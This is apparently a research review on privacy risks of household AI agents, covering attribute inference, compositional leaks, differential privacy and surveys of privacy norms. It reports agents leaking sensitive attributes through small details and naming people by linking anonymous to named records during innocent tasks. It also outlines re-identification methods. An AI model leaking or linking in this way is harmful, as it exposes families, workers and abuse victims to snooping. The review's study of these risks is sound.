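According to Thees and colleagues, Staab and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models could infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex from short pieces of public text. The best result was 85% accuracy on the first guess, at about a hundredth of the cost and 240 times the speed of human investigators. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that even basic classifiers trained on Reddit comments often beat a naive guess at the writer's gender, country of origin or personality type, though the results varied a good deal between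 forums and attributes.

These numbers probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that most of what people post has no bearing on their personal attributes, and that performance would probably fall a long way on unfiltered activity. A real snooper also doesn't know in advance which attributes can be found.

A household agent writes on the family's behalf and may include clues that the family would have left out. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten fictional users. Each user's memory held 27 everyday statements, plus three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as a tax record that itemised insulin. The assistant then answered a routine message about a hotel, a journey or a meal. A second model read only the reply and made up to three guesses at the user's private attributes.

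The researchers scored leakage only on tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records. They also ran every test without those records and subtracted the result, because a guesser will sometimes say "hypertension" and be right by luck. The clues that remained were mostly small acts of consideration:

| Attribute | Details in the assistants' replies |
|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | A mini-fridge for temperature-sensitive medication; an unsweetened drink |
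| Gout | Cutting back on red meat and alcohol |
| Insomnia | A room away from the lifts; no caffeine after 3 pm |
| Pregnancy | Fully cooked food; an aisle seat; easy access to a toilet |
| Judaism | Getting back before sundown on Friday |
| Islam | No pork in shared dishes; a quiet space for prayer |
| Low income | A longer ride to save money |

Several of these details reveal little on their own. Many people like an aisle seat or avoid undercooked food. But when a reply includes both requests and one for a nearby toilet, fewer explanations fit.

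Telling the assistants not to overshare stopped most direct statements of the attribute. With that instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol never stated it, but the guesser still inferred it in 25.2% of cases. Sonnet 5.5 stated it in 0.9% of cases, and the guesser inferred it in 16.2%. The corresponding figures were 0% and 16.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 14.7% and 37.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, which did worst. Without the instruction, high reasoning effort reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's direct statements from 18.1% to 4.9%, but reduced inferable cases only from 45.8% to 39.8%. Removing the attribute's name from the assistant's memory, while leaving the surrounding details, reduced inferable cases by about seven percentage points without the instruction and made almost no difference with it.

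Huang and colleagues drew five replies for each case and counted the case if any of the five gave the attribute away, so 25.2% is not the chance that any one message leaks. They also counted a statement as direct only if it contained a word from a short list, such as "diabetic". A reply that mentioned carrying insulin on board or asked for a kosher meal therefore counted as inference, although most people would consider it revealing. The guesser also had instructions to look for secrets, unlike a busy hotel receptionist. Even so, the result counts against relying on a search for sensitive words in outgoing messages.

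Huang and colleagues suggest that the agent ask whether the room has a fridge and leave out the medicine. If asking about the fridge would still reveal something, the agent can explain the risk and let the user decide.

### Agents that link records to people

Agents can also identify people by matching an anonymous record against a named one. In 2008, Narayanan and Shmatikov showed how to match film ratings that Netflix had released without names to people whose tastes were partly known from elsewhere. Their method needed hand-built scoring rules. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) began with the same problem in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They gave agents a plain-language description of the task, 1,000 anonymous rating histories, and a few ratings by one of those users in which some stars and dates had been altered.

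With eight known ratings, both the classical method and the agents succeeded nearly every time. With only two, an agent running GPT-5 found the right person in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% for the classical method. Claude 4.5 did worse than the classical method, at 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples, because it tended to leave several candidates unresolved. The classical method also reached 60.2% when the researchers let it tolerate larger errors in the dates. The right person was always among the 1,000, which a real attacker could not count on.

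Ko and colleagues then tried records with no list of candidates. From a set of search histories that AOL released in 2006, they chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. An agent with web access identified 10 people whom the researchers could confirm. It also identified six scientists from interviews with the names removed, and one person from 30 masked chatbot conversations, where the researchers could check against a group of at most 12 people. Ko and colleagues selected the richest material, so these counts show that such identification happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

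Ko and colleagues' most worrying experiment for a household agent is InferLink, a test in which the user may not want anybody identified. Each case has two tables of ten people, one anonymous and one not, with exactly one person in both. The tables share five columns, two of which contain unusual details. In one version, the user asks an innocent question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. In another, the user asks the agent to find somebody who is in both tables. The researchers counted a case as linked if the agent named the match at any point.

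| Model | Linked during an innocent task | Linked on request | Linked during an innocent task, with a privacy instruction | Innocent-task score without and with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40% | 48% | 5% | 0.82, 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 85% | 0% | 0.87, 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 92% | 7% | 0.97, 0.92 |

The same problem could arise when a parent asks an agent to compare an anonymous survey about school meals with the class contact list to see whether families who live far away prefer hot lunches. The agent, trying to help, might reply that the furious answer about nut allergies came from the Hendersons.

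InferLink's design makes this linking fairly likely. Every scenario requires both tables, so even an honest analyst would naturally match the rows, and with only ten people in a table, few rows are easy to confuse. Still, GPT-5 usually answered the innocent question without naming anybody, so the linking was avoidable, whereas Claude 4.5 usually named somebody. The privacy instruction nearly eliminated the linking and lowered task scores modestly. Scores fell much more when the user named a particular target, with Claude 4.5's dropping from 0.99 to 0.45, though some of those refusals were arguably correct.

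Facts that identify nobody can also help a snooper. Mireshghallah and Li describe a case in which ChatGPT's research tool found the name of somebody's cat in a comment in a web page's code. People use their pets' names to answer password-recovery questions. An agent selling a pushchair therefore has no reason to tell the buyer the name of the family's dog, though it would need to give that name to a kennel.

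### Wrong guesses and documented harm

A method with high accuracy can still make many wrong guesses when it looks for something rare. Suppose a method for detecting empty homes is right 94% of the time for both empty and occupied homes, and 30 of a town's 1,000 homes are empty this week. It will flag about 28 empty homes and 58 occupied ones, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. Someone who also knows that a household's dog is in kennels is much more likely to be right about that home, so combining facts matters more than the quality of any single detector.

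In the Swiss location study, the agents gave a wrong name to only one of the 18 people whom nobody could have fully identified. But more than half of the participants were identifiable. If only one person in ten were, and the agents performed at the same rates, 1,000 attempts would produce about 72 right names and 50 wrong ones. The estimate of 50 is based on a single error, so the actual number could easily be 10 or 200.

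A burglar who guesses that a home is empty can ring the doorbell to check, but when police act on a wrong guess, the residents suffer. Something like this happened in Sacramento, where the city's electricity utility spent more than a decade searching its records for the police, looking for homes that might be growing cannabis. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented the people who sued, the searches covered all 650,000 customers and included hourly readings. The utility sent the police more than 33,000 tips about homes with supposedly high usage.

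High electricity use was a crude basis for suspicion. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) reports that the utility's own analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or simply a large house could explain it. The threshold for suspicion nevertheless kept falling from 7,000 kilowatt-hours a month in 2014. The plaintiffs argued that the programme criminalised innocent people, led to menacing encounters with the police and fell hardest on Asian residents. According to EFF, their amended complaint alleges that one police official passed on only the Asian-sounding names from a list.

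The county court ended the programme in 2025. It held that searching everyone's data without a reported crime was not an investigation, and that the utility had broken a state law on the confidentiality of usage data. It dismissed a separate claim under the California constitution. EFF, which argued the winning side, doesn't say how many tips were wrong. But the court's ruling and the scale of the searches make the programme a solid example of harm from household data. The programme needed only meter readings and a threshold to flag homes, without any artificial intelligence.

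Evidence also suggests that burglars use knowledge of when people are away. In February 2025 federal prosecutors charged seven men over break-ins at the homes of American football and basketball players. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Florida alleges in *Seven Chilean Nationals Charged Following Nationwide Burglaries Of Several Professional Athletes* that the group took valuables worth over $2 million while the players were away or on the field. Several of the alleged burglaries happened during home games, so an absence of a few hours was enough. The defendants are presumed innocent.

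Teams publish their schedules, as Fox News' *Chilean migrants charged in Travis Kelce, Patrick Mahomes, Joe Burrow multimillion-dollar heists* notes, so the burglars did not have to infer very much. The case supports only the last step of the empty-house example, from a known absence to a burglary. It is not evidence for the earlier step, in which a stranger works out the absence from a thermostat, a grocery order and a dog.

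Good figures on that earlier step may take a while to appear, because few researchers work on it. Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for conversations. The remaining 8% covered inferring people's attributes, leaks by agents and the gathering of scattered public facts.

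## Measuring what a set of disclosures reveals

Nobody has good error rates for inferring that a house is empty, but researchers have defined what it means for facts to reveal something together. Putting numbers into that definition shows what an agent would need to know to tell a safe set of disclosures from a dangerous one.

### Three conditions for a compositional leak

Qiao and colleagues define the risk for an agent that reads from several tools. Let S be a conclusion, I the user's instruction, and o₁ to o_N the outputs of the tools. A body of information O supports S, written O ⊢ S, if P(S | O) ≥ δ. In words, the probability of S given O reaches a threshold δ. A leak is compositional if it meets three conditions:

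| Condition | In symbols | In the household |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion is sensitive | S ∈ S_sens | The family wouldn't want strangers to know that the house is empty |
| No single source supports it | (I, oᵢ) ⊬ S for every i | The thermostat setting, the grocery pause and the kennel booking each have everyday explanations |
| All the sources together support it | (I, o₁, …, o_N) ⊢ S | Someone with all three facts concludes that the family is away |

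Qiao and colleagues also count cases where two of several sources are enough, so some of the outputs may be irrelevant. The formulas include the instruction because it can reveal information too. If a parent types "ask the neighbour to put the bins out while we're in Spain", the instruction alone supports the conclusion, and the leak is an ordinary one.

The list of sensitive conclusions, S_sens, is drawn from ten laws and standards and sorted into fifteen categories, including location. It is therefore a legal substitute for a norm, of the kind Shvartzshnaider and Duddu criticise. The threshold δ is supposed to depend on the domain, but Qiao and colleagues never give it a value. To build TOP-Bench, their test of agents, they had language models judge, yes or no, whether each output supported the conclusion on its own and whether all the outputs did together. Human experts then reviewed the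 cases.

These conditions concern what an agent can conclude from what it reads. They apply equally to a recipient if o₁ to o_N are the facts that the recipient has received.

### The empty house in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 5% of homes like this one are empty in an ordinary week, so the odds that it is empty are 1 to 19. The thermostat is in economy mode in 60% of empty homes and 10% of occupied ones, a likelihood ratio of 6. The figures for the grocery pause are 50% and 5%, a ratio of 10, and those for the kennel booking are 40% and 5%, a ratio of 8. Anyone who learns one of these facts should multiply the odds by its ratio.

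| Facts known | Combined ratio | Probability that the house is empty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| Thermostat | 6 | 24% |
| Kennel | 8 | 30% |
| Groceries | 10 | 34% |
| Thermostat and kennel | 48 | 72% |
| Thermostat and groceries | 60 | 76% |
| Kennel and groceries | 80 | 81% |
| All three | 480 | 96% |

With a threshold of 90%, only the full set counts as a leak. With a threshold of 50%, any two facts are enough, so an agent that has told the pushchair buyer about the dog and the heating has already leaked. With a threshold of 30%, the grocery pause alone is enough, so the case is no longer compositional even though the facts are the same. The right threshold depends on what the recipient might do, and a burglar who can check whether anyone is home by ringing the doorbell needs much less than 90%.

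Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the facts are independent both among empty homes and among occupied homes. Suppose instead that a holiday setting in the grocery app both pauses the groceries and turns down the heating. The thermostat then adds no information beyond the grocery pause. If the shared setting has a ratio of 10, the three facts together give 81% and no longer reach 90%.

Builders complicate the inference more, because they can explain all three facts at once. Suppose one occupied home in 200 has builders in, and every such family turns the heating down, boards the dog and has no kitchen to cook in. Each fact alone is as informative as before, but the three now occur together in about 0.52% of occupied homes, up from 0.025%. The combined ratio therefore falls from 480 to 23, and the probability from 96% to 55%. Adding the kennel booking to the thermostat and the groceries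 even lowers the probability slightly, from 63% to 55%, because a boarded dog is better evidence here of builders than of a holiday.

What the recipient already knows matters just as much. A neighbour who saw the dog leave for the kennel starts with a 30% probability that the home is empty, and learning the grocery date raises it to 81%. That single fact from the agent is enough to cross a 50% threshold. An agent that assumed the neighbour knew nothing would calculate 34% and send the date. General knowledge has a similar effect. If 20% of such homes are empty during the school holidays, every pair of facts raises the probability above 90%.

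A threshold also doesn't measure how much the agent contributed. A message that raises someone's confidence from 89% to 91% crosses a 90% threshold, but one that raises it from 5% to 85% does not. *MNC* (2026), a study of private communication between agents, avoids this problem by measuring excess leakage, or how much an attacker learns from the agents' internal messages beyond what the public output already reveals.

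### Mutual information

Mutual information measures the average gain. For a secret S and a message M, it is I(S; M) = H(S) − H(S | M), where H(S) is the uncertainty about the secret, in bits, and H(S | M) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the message. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, while whether the house is empty has only about 0.29 bits, because the answer is usually no. If the three facts are independent in the way described above, telling a stranger all three readings, whatever they are, removes 0.12 bits on average.

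That average obscures the case that matters, the roughly six homes in 1,000 that show all three signs. For those homes, the stranger's remaining uncertainty is 0.23 bits, hardly less than at the start, because the stranger has gone from being fairly sure that somebody is in to being fairly sure that nobody is. Mutual information treats these two kinds of confidence alike, although the second is more useful to a burglar. It is therefore better suited to comparing designs that will send thousands of messages than to deciding whether to send a particular message.

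### Why limits on each step don't bound the whole

An agent can limit what each message reveals and still give away a secret through several messages together. Suppose a parent texts the plumber a random four-digit number, then emails the alarm code with that number added to it, digit by digit and without carrying. The text alone has zero mutual information with the code, and so does the email, because every code is equally compatible with it. But anyone who has both messages can recover the code by subtracting the number.

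If the messages are independent once the secret is fixed, the total leak can't exceed the sum of the separate leaks. The three household facts meet this condition in the simplest version of the example, but an agent can't assume that its messages will. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, calls composition the outcome that controls on individual steps address least.

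Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyse a chain of N agents. Agent i holds a secret Sᵢ, receives the previous agent's output and passes on its own output Oᵢ. Each agent respects a limit, I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri prove that the final output satisfies

I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ Σ 2^(N−i) εᵢ.

With five agents and the same limit ε for each, the bound is 31ε, and the first agent accounts for 16ε of it. The proof assumes that the secrets are independent and that an earlier secret can influence later outputs only through what the agents pass along. The adversary sees only the final output.

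Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's upper bound doesn't show that leakage ever grows that fast, although they interpret the result as amplification. Under their assumptions, leakage can't grow that fast. What Oᵢ reveals about all the secrets so far has two parts. The part about agent i's own secret is at most εᵢ. The part about earlier secrets is at most what the previous output revealed, because those secrets can reach Oᵢ only through that output. Adding this up along the chain gives a bound of Σ εᵢ, which is 5ε for five agents.

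So limits on each agent bound what the whole chain reveals, but a household doesn't meet the assumptions. Its three records aren't independent secrets, because one holiday produced them all. The theorem also assumes that the adversary has only one message, while the neighbour may see several and combine them.

Their experiments don't demonstrate the amplification either. On medical exam questions, with one of the models and no privacy training, estimated leakage per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. The rate at which an adversary failed to guess the sensitive information fell from 42% to 21%. These results suggest that longer chains can be less private, but the leakage figure averages what each agent reveals about its own secret. The theorem takes that per-agent leakage as given and bounds the total, which the comparison of chain lengths doesn't report.

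*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found no sustained build-up of disclosures over 20 turns in 970 runs. About 62% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns. This is reassuring about agents that disclose protected facts directly, since most of them do so early, but less so about the mosaic effect, because the count covers only protected values that agents disclosed and not conclusions that someone draws from several harmless values.

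### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that does add up. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 for the analysis of databases. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases X and X′ that differ in one record, and any set of results R,

Pr[M(X) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X′) ∈ R].

The algorithm achieves this by adding random noise. When ε is small, changing one person's record hardly changes the chance of any result.

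In terms of the household example, e^ε is a cap on the likelihood ratio. If ε is 1 and the record shows whether a house is empty, no result can have a ratio above 2.7, so someone who starts at 5% can't end above 12.5%. The cap on the ratio holds whatever the recipient already knows, so nobody has to estimate what the recipient knows. Ratios multiply, so the values of ε add. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) states that t releases, each with a guarantee of ε, have a joint guarantee of tε. Three releases with ε = 1 could therefore raise the 5% to at most 51%. This rule requires fresh noise for each release, so it doesn't cover the two alarm-code messages, which share a random number.

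The guarantee covers what a person's own data adds. It doesn't ensure that nobody will learn anything about that person, and *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) recounts Dwork's proof that no useful release of statistics can. Dwork's example was the radio presenter Terry Gross. Someone who knows how Gross's height compares with that of the average woman of some country will learn her height from a survey that reports the average, even though she took no part. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) describes a smoker whose insurer may raise his premium after a study shows that smoking causes cancer, a conclusion the study would have reached without him.

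This promise makes sense for statistics about many people. Suppose an energy company publishes how many of 10,000 homes were empty last week. One home changes the count by one, so an error of one or two is enough to hide whether that home was empty. If the count is about 500, it is still useful with that error.

A single household can't hide its data among many other people's, so it would have to use the local model of differential privacy, in which people add noise to their own data before sending it to anyone. With ε = 1, the standard method for a yes-or-no question gives the true answer 73% of the time. For a choice among 14 arrival dates, the equivalent method gives the right date 17% of the time, which is too unreliable for a kennel to take bookings.

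The unit of protection is also a poor fit. *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) defines the guarantee for an agent's messages over datasets that differ in one record, but a household's holiday affects several records. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) explains that the guarantee weakens to kε for a group of k people, and the same arithmetic applies to k records. If each hourly heating reading is a record, a week's absence affects 168 of them. An apparently strict ε of 0.1 then becomes 16.8, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 20 million.

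Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* that language has no universal unit of sensitive information. Protecting a whole conversation takes so much noise that the text becomes useless, while protecting single words leaves the context intact. If software replaces a drug's name with that of a similar drug, the reader still learns roughly what is wrong with the patient. Much of the research that Ganesh and colleagues reviewed uses differential privacy, but none of the 11 public tools they found for protecting prompts uses it.

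Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-DP*, weaken the method's guarantee to make it usable for one person. The user marks each fact in a profile as shared or withheld. The software replaces a withheld fact with a random category from a public list, favouring categories close to the truth. One user shared the job title "cultural project manager" but withheld some internships in European cultural projects. The guarantee covers only what the release adds to the shared facts, so it still holds even if someone can infer the internships from the job title. One version of their method therefore also blurs or removes shared facts that point to withheld ones, though no theorem covers that step.

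In tests on 500 records, this version kept 89% of the shared facts and disclosed at most 35% of the withheld ones. These measurements are better evidence than the formal guarantee, because the guarantee weakens as ε grows and the tests used values from 2 to 8,192. Even at ε = 64, the value in the internship example, the guarantee allows a ratio 28 digits long.

### Joining differential privacy to contextual integrity

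The mathematics of differential privacy doesn't determine which ε is acceptable, or whether a flow should have noise at all. Benthall and Cummings (2024), in *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, leave those questions to contextual integrity. They add a sixth parameter to the flow norm, the transmission property, which describes what a technique does to the information on the way, such as "with no protection" or "with differential privacy in the local model, ε = ½". The transmission principle still states the social condition, such as consent or a legal duty. People can then ask whether the technique achieves what the norm requires.

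Their case study is the United States census. The Census Bureau has to publish population counts that are accurate enough for drawing electoral districts, but the law forbids it to publish anything that identifies a person. Before 2020, it protected people by swapping some of their details between records. After its own researchers showed that most Americans could still be re-identified, it switched to differential privacy. The switch led to a legal dispute that the original five parameters can't describe, because they are the same under both techniques. Even adding "with differential privacy" is too vague, because the counts are useless for drawing districts at ε = 0 and protect nobody at a very large ε.

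Benthall and Cummings don't choose a value of ε for the census, and they concede that norms about differential privacy haven't settled, partly because many people don't understand it. Their division of labour is still useful for a household. A kennel needs exact dates for a booking, so the family should give them without noise and has to rely on the kennel's discretion. The energy company's statistics still serve their purpose with noise added, so a norm can require it.

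### What nobody can supply

To do any of these calculations for a real family, an agent would need figures that nobody has, such as how often occupied homes pause their grocery deliveries while the dog is in kennels. The agent can keep a log of what it has told the neighbour, but not of what the neighbour has seen over the fence. It also can't know what others will disclose later. For example, the kennel may post a photograph of the dog next week, or a cousin may post one of the beach.

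Researchers usually make an assumption about what the recipient already knows. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, model the secret as a function of what the attacker knew beforehand and the answers it has collected. In their experiments, they choose what the attacker knows and give it a correct plan of which questions to ask, so their results approximate the worst case for a known attacker. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, assumes that the observer has the agent's record and no other data about the user, which probably understates what a relative or colleague could infer. *MNC* runs a set of attackers and reports the largest leak any of them achieves, so its figure depends on how good the best attacker is. Huang and colleagues have a second model read the assistant's reply in the recipient's place.

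Population statistics can replace some of the missing frequencies. *Probabilistic Reasoning with LLMs for k-anonymity Estimation* (2025) describes BRANCH, a method that estimates how many people fit everything a text discloses. A language model orders the disclosed facts, identifies which depend on which, and estimates each probability from the demographic statistics it has learned. Multiplying the population by these probabilities gives k, the expected number of matches. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a city has a million residents, of whom 1% are nurses and 1% are pregnant. Treating the two facts as independent gives 100 pregnant nurses. But if 2% of nurses are pregnant, because most nurses are women of working age, there are 200.

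*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) uses these estimates to reduce what a query reveals before it goes to an outside model. The method suits judging whether details reveal who someone is, but it is less helpful for judging whether they reveal that a house is empty. The kennel and the grocer already know the family's name, and a language model's training data probably contains much more about how many nurses there are than about how people prepare for holidays.

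Designers can also set a budget for how much an agent discloses and stop it from sharing more once it reaches the limit. *PlanTwin* (2026), a system that limits what a cloud-based planning model sees of a user's files and data, caps the total disclosure for each object. Over a session of 58 tasks, the budgets ran out and the system shut out eight objects, but plan quality fell only from 0.773 to 0.767. A budget leaves some room for what other people disclose later, though nobody can say how much is enough. And if each object has its own budget, the thermostat, the grocery order and the kennel booking can all stay within their limits while together they show that the house is empty.

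## Finding out which disclosures people and the law accept

Even if an agent could calculate exactly what a neighbour will conclude from its messages, it would still need to know which of those conclusions the family would mind. Researchers usually study norms about sharing information by asking people about one disclosure at a time.

### Surveys of single flows

In a factorial vignette survey, researchers write a sentence that describes an information flow, with slots for the parameters of contextual integrity. They fill the slots with different values and ask people how acceptable each version is. Since the rest of the sentence stays the same, the ratings indicate how much each parameter matters.

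In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) used this method on eight smart-home devices, including a thermostat, a door lock and a power meter. They varied the recipient, the type of information and the condition, and discarded combinations that made no sense, such as a fridge reporting its owner's heart rate. This left 3,840 information flows. Each of 1,731 American adults rated about 80 of them on a scale from −2 (completely unacceptable) to 2 (completely acceptable). The survey took less than six hours and cost $2,800.

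People disliked most of the flows. Consent was the only condition that produced a positive average for every recipient. Flows for advertising averaged −1.24 at best, and people rarely accepted a flow just because a privacy policy allowed it. People were most comfortable with the owner's immediate family, who got positive averages under every condition.

The averages ranged from −1.53 to 1.38 across recipients and conditions, but only from −0.87 to −0.23 across devices and types of information. The design may have exaggerated this difference. Each participant rated one device sending one type of information, so they could compare a doctor with the police but not sleeping habits with a video recording. The type of information also mattered in combination with the device. Eating habits scored −0.35 when a fridge sent them and −0.53 or lower when any other device did.

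*Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Abdi, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to voice assistants such as Alexa. The 1,738 participants, about half of whom used such an assistant, rated how acceptable they found flows of 15 types of data. These included thermostat logs, shopping history, reminders and whether the door was locked, all of which could help someone work out that a family is away. When the recipient was a person, such as a partner, neighbour or housekeeper, acceptance depended most on who that person was, and then on the type of data. When the recipient was a company or an agency, acceptance again depended most on which one it was, but then on conditions such as a right to delete the data.

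The layout of the questions in the same survey seems to have affected the answers. For companies and agencies, people were less willing to accept a flow with a stated purpose and no safeguards than a flow with neither. A purpose such as sending a taxi to the right address probably doesn't make sharing less acceptable. More likely, the option "no condition" made the lack of safeguards obvious because it appeared in a list next to five of them.

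The newer surveys about chatbots don't fully agree with the surveys about homes. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 American ChatGPT users to rate 30 scenarios each in which an organisation received their conversations. Only consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details affected the ratings. The recipient, purpose and content had no detectable effect. One possible reason is that every recipient was an institution, such as a hospital, an insurer or a technology company, and participants may have objected to all of them. By contrast, anonymity rarely made a significant difference in the smart-home survey by Apthorpe and colleagues. Designers therefore can't assume that norms for chat logs also apply to smart-home data.

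Tran and colleagues' participants also said they wouldn't give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200 a month. A household agent can't do much without that sort of access. People who have already connected an agent to their email have evidently decided otherwise, so their norms may differ from those of the participants.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CIDER* that acceptance depends a lot on how a message is worded. They took 60 scenarios from a collection of disclosures that violate privacy norms and wrote nine versions of each message, varying how detailed it was and how easily it identified the subject. The 169 participants accepted 74% of the vaguest anonymous versions and 29% of the most detailed versions that directly identified the person. Overall, participants accepted half of the messages, although every scenario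 supposedly broke a norm. So leaving out some details is often a better option for the agent than sharing everything or withholding the message. For example, it could ask the neighbour to take this week's groceries without mentioning the 19th.

### Inferred facts and combinations

A few researchers have asked people about conclusions as well as data. In *What Is It About Location?* (2020), Martin and Nissenbaum had a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans rate scenarios about location tracking. People reacted much more to tracking that revealed a place, such as home or work, than to tracking described as GPS coordinates. The length of the tracking affected their ratings only when the scenario didn't state what somebody had inferred. Martin and Nissenbaum suggest that people may worry about long tracking mainly because it reveals more. If so, asking people about a conclusion is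 a better guide to what they mind than asking about the data behind it.

Apthorpe and colleagues also included in their survey some facts that a device or recipient would have to infer, such as when the owner is at home. They concluded that people were especially likely to object to sharing that fact. This supports the norm behind the empty-house example, but each information flow in the survey came from a single device.

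Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories. Comfort averaged about 4 out of 5 across 215 inferences, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. One woman, for example, was startled that the system had inferred that she might be socially isolated.

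The same people cared a lot about who would use an inference. Their comfort averaged 3.75 for the AI company using it to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside services using it to act for them. A kennel's booking system that received conclusions from a household agent would be in the last group. The participants were mostly daily users who volunteered their chat histories, so they are probably more comfortable than most people. The order of the three recipients is likely to be more reliable than the averages.

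Wrong inferences can bother people more than right ones. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) reports that people were comfortable with accurate inferences from their phone data 66% of the time, but with extremely inaccurate ones only 27% of the time. If a cleaner cancels three visits because she has found a better job, and an agent tells the family she works for that she is ill, she may be more upset than if the agent had been right.

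*Users' Concern for Privacy in Context-Aware Reasoning Systems* (Forstmann, Giaretta and Renoux, 2020) came closest to studying combinations. Its 287 American participants read about 13 home and body sensors. Half of them also learned what software can infer by combining the readings, for example that bathroom humidity and temperature, together with other signals, can reveal when someone is using the toilet. That half was no more worried about having the sensors but slightly more worried about who could see the data, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The explanation didn't change how much people believed could be inferred, so it's unclear why it worried them.

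Participants in that study still rated one sensor at a time. None of these researchers asked people to rate several disclosures to the same recipient, so there is almost no direct evidence about which combinations people accept.

Ratings of single flows can't fill this gap. Suppose two parents, when asked about each fact separately, both accept telling the pushchair buyer about the dog, the heating and the grocery date. One parent doesn't mind if he knows all three, while the other would object to any two, yet their survey answers are identical. Three facts can form seven sets, and the parents have rated only three of them. With ten facts, they would have rated 10 of 1,023. Adding up the ratings doesn't help either, because a set can do far more harm than its facts do separately.

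Researchers could ask people about sets of facts directly, but the cost rises quickly with the size of the set. Apthorpe and colleagues covered 48 facts, each a device and a type of information. At their price per flow, rating every pair of facts with the same recipients and conditions would cost about $66,000, and every group of three about $1 million. People would also need to know what each set reveals before they could judge it, and Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which users struggled to predict what a model could infer from their text.

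It would take less work to ask people about the conclusion, for example whether a stranger may know that the house is empty until the 19th. The location study suggests that people can answer such questions. But someone, or the agent, would still have to work out which sets of facts lead a particular recipient to that conclusion.

### Disagreement inside the home

Apthorpe and colleagues asked only about data on a device's owner, and Abdi and colleagues only about data on the person speaking to the assistant. But data collected in a home also covers partners, children, guests and employees, whose preferences may differ.

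*Who Cares?*, a 2025 survey by Frik, Zhan and colleagues, asked 761 Americans to imagine being either the owner of a smart device or someone it recorded (a housemate, an overnight guest, an Airbnb guest or a domestic worker). Of those playing the owner, 44% thought it acceptable for the owner to share the other person's data, compared with 25% of those playing the other person. People in the owner's role also accepted more reasons for the owner to receive the data, including to monitor work. Yet role alone had no significant effect on ratings of the detailed scenarios, which depended mostly on who received the data and for what purpose. The two groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what the owner may do, and less about what companies or the government may do.

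These participants were imagining a role, and real cleaners and nannies have more to lose. Frik and colleagues describe earlier research in which domestic workers avoided discussing devices with their employers, partly because they feared it would raise doubts about their honesty. An agent shouldn't take a cleaner's silence as consent. Cobb, Bhagavatula and Garrett (2021) found that people affected by others' devices often imagined talking openly with the owner and reaching an agreement. That may work well between friends, but a cleaner would be negotiating with someone who can fire her.

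Families also differ in how they settle such questions. *Smart Spaces, Private Lives*, a study of Saudi households, reports that families there negotiate privacy collectively and that family hierarchy shapes the result. An agent that asked each resident separately, as an American designer might think fair, could break a household norm.

The evidence about teenagers is especially thin, because Apthorpe, Frik and Monteiro all recruited adults. Forstmann and colleagues found that people worried more about relatives and doctors seeing data from sensors in the home than from sensors on the body, and suggest that relatives can confront people about embarrassing behaviour. A teenager would probably have the same worry if their parents could see that the front door opened at 2 a.m.

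Average ratings are most dangerous when one partner abuses the other. Partners were the most acceptable human recipients of household data in the survey by Abdi and colleagues, so an agent that followed the majority would share most freely with a partner. In research with 89 survivors of partner abuse and professionals, published in 2018, Diana Freed and colleagues found that many abusers need little technical skill, because they already have access to the victim's device or account and use its ordinary features. The abuser may also be the person who set up the home's devices. Frik and colleagues mention a four-country study in which people who weren't male were less likely to have configured the devices, even when they used them most.

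A household agent could make this kind of surveillance easier. An abuser who now has to read through door logs and receipts could ask the agent whether his wife has been anywhere unusual this week. A worried husband might ask the same question, and the agent can't reliably tell the two men apart. It can't answer "she asked me not to say", because this reveals that she has something to hide. If the agent refuses such questions, it would have to do so by default for every adult in every home.

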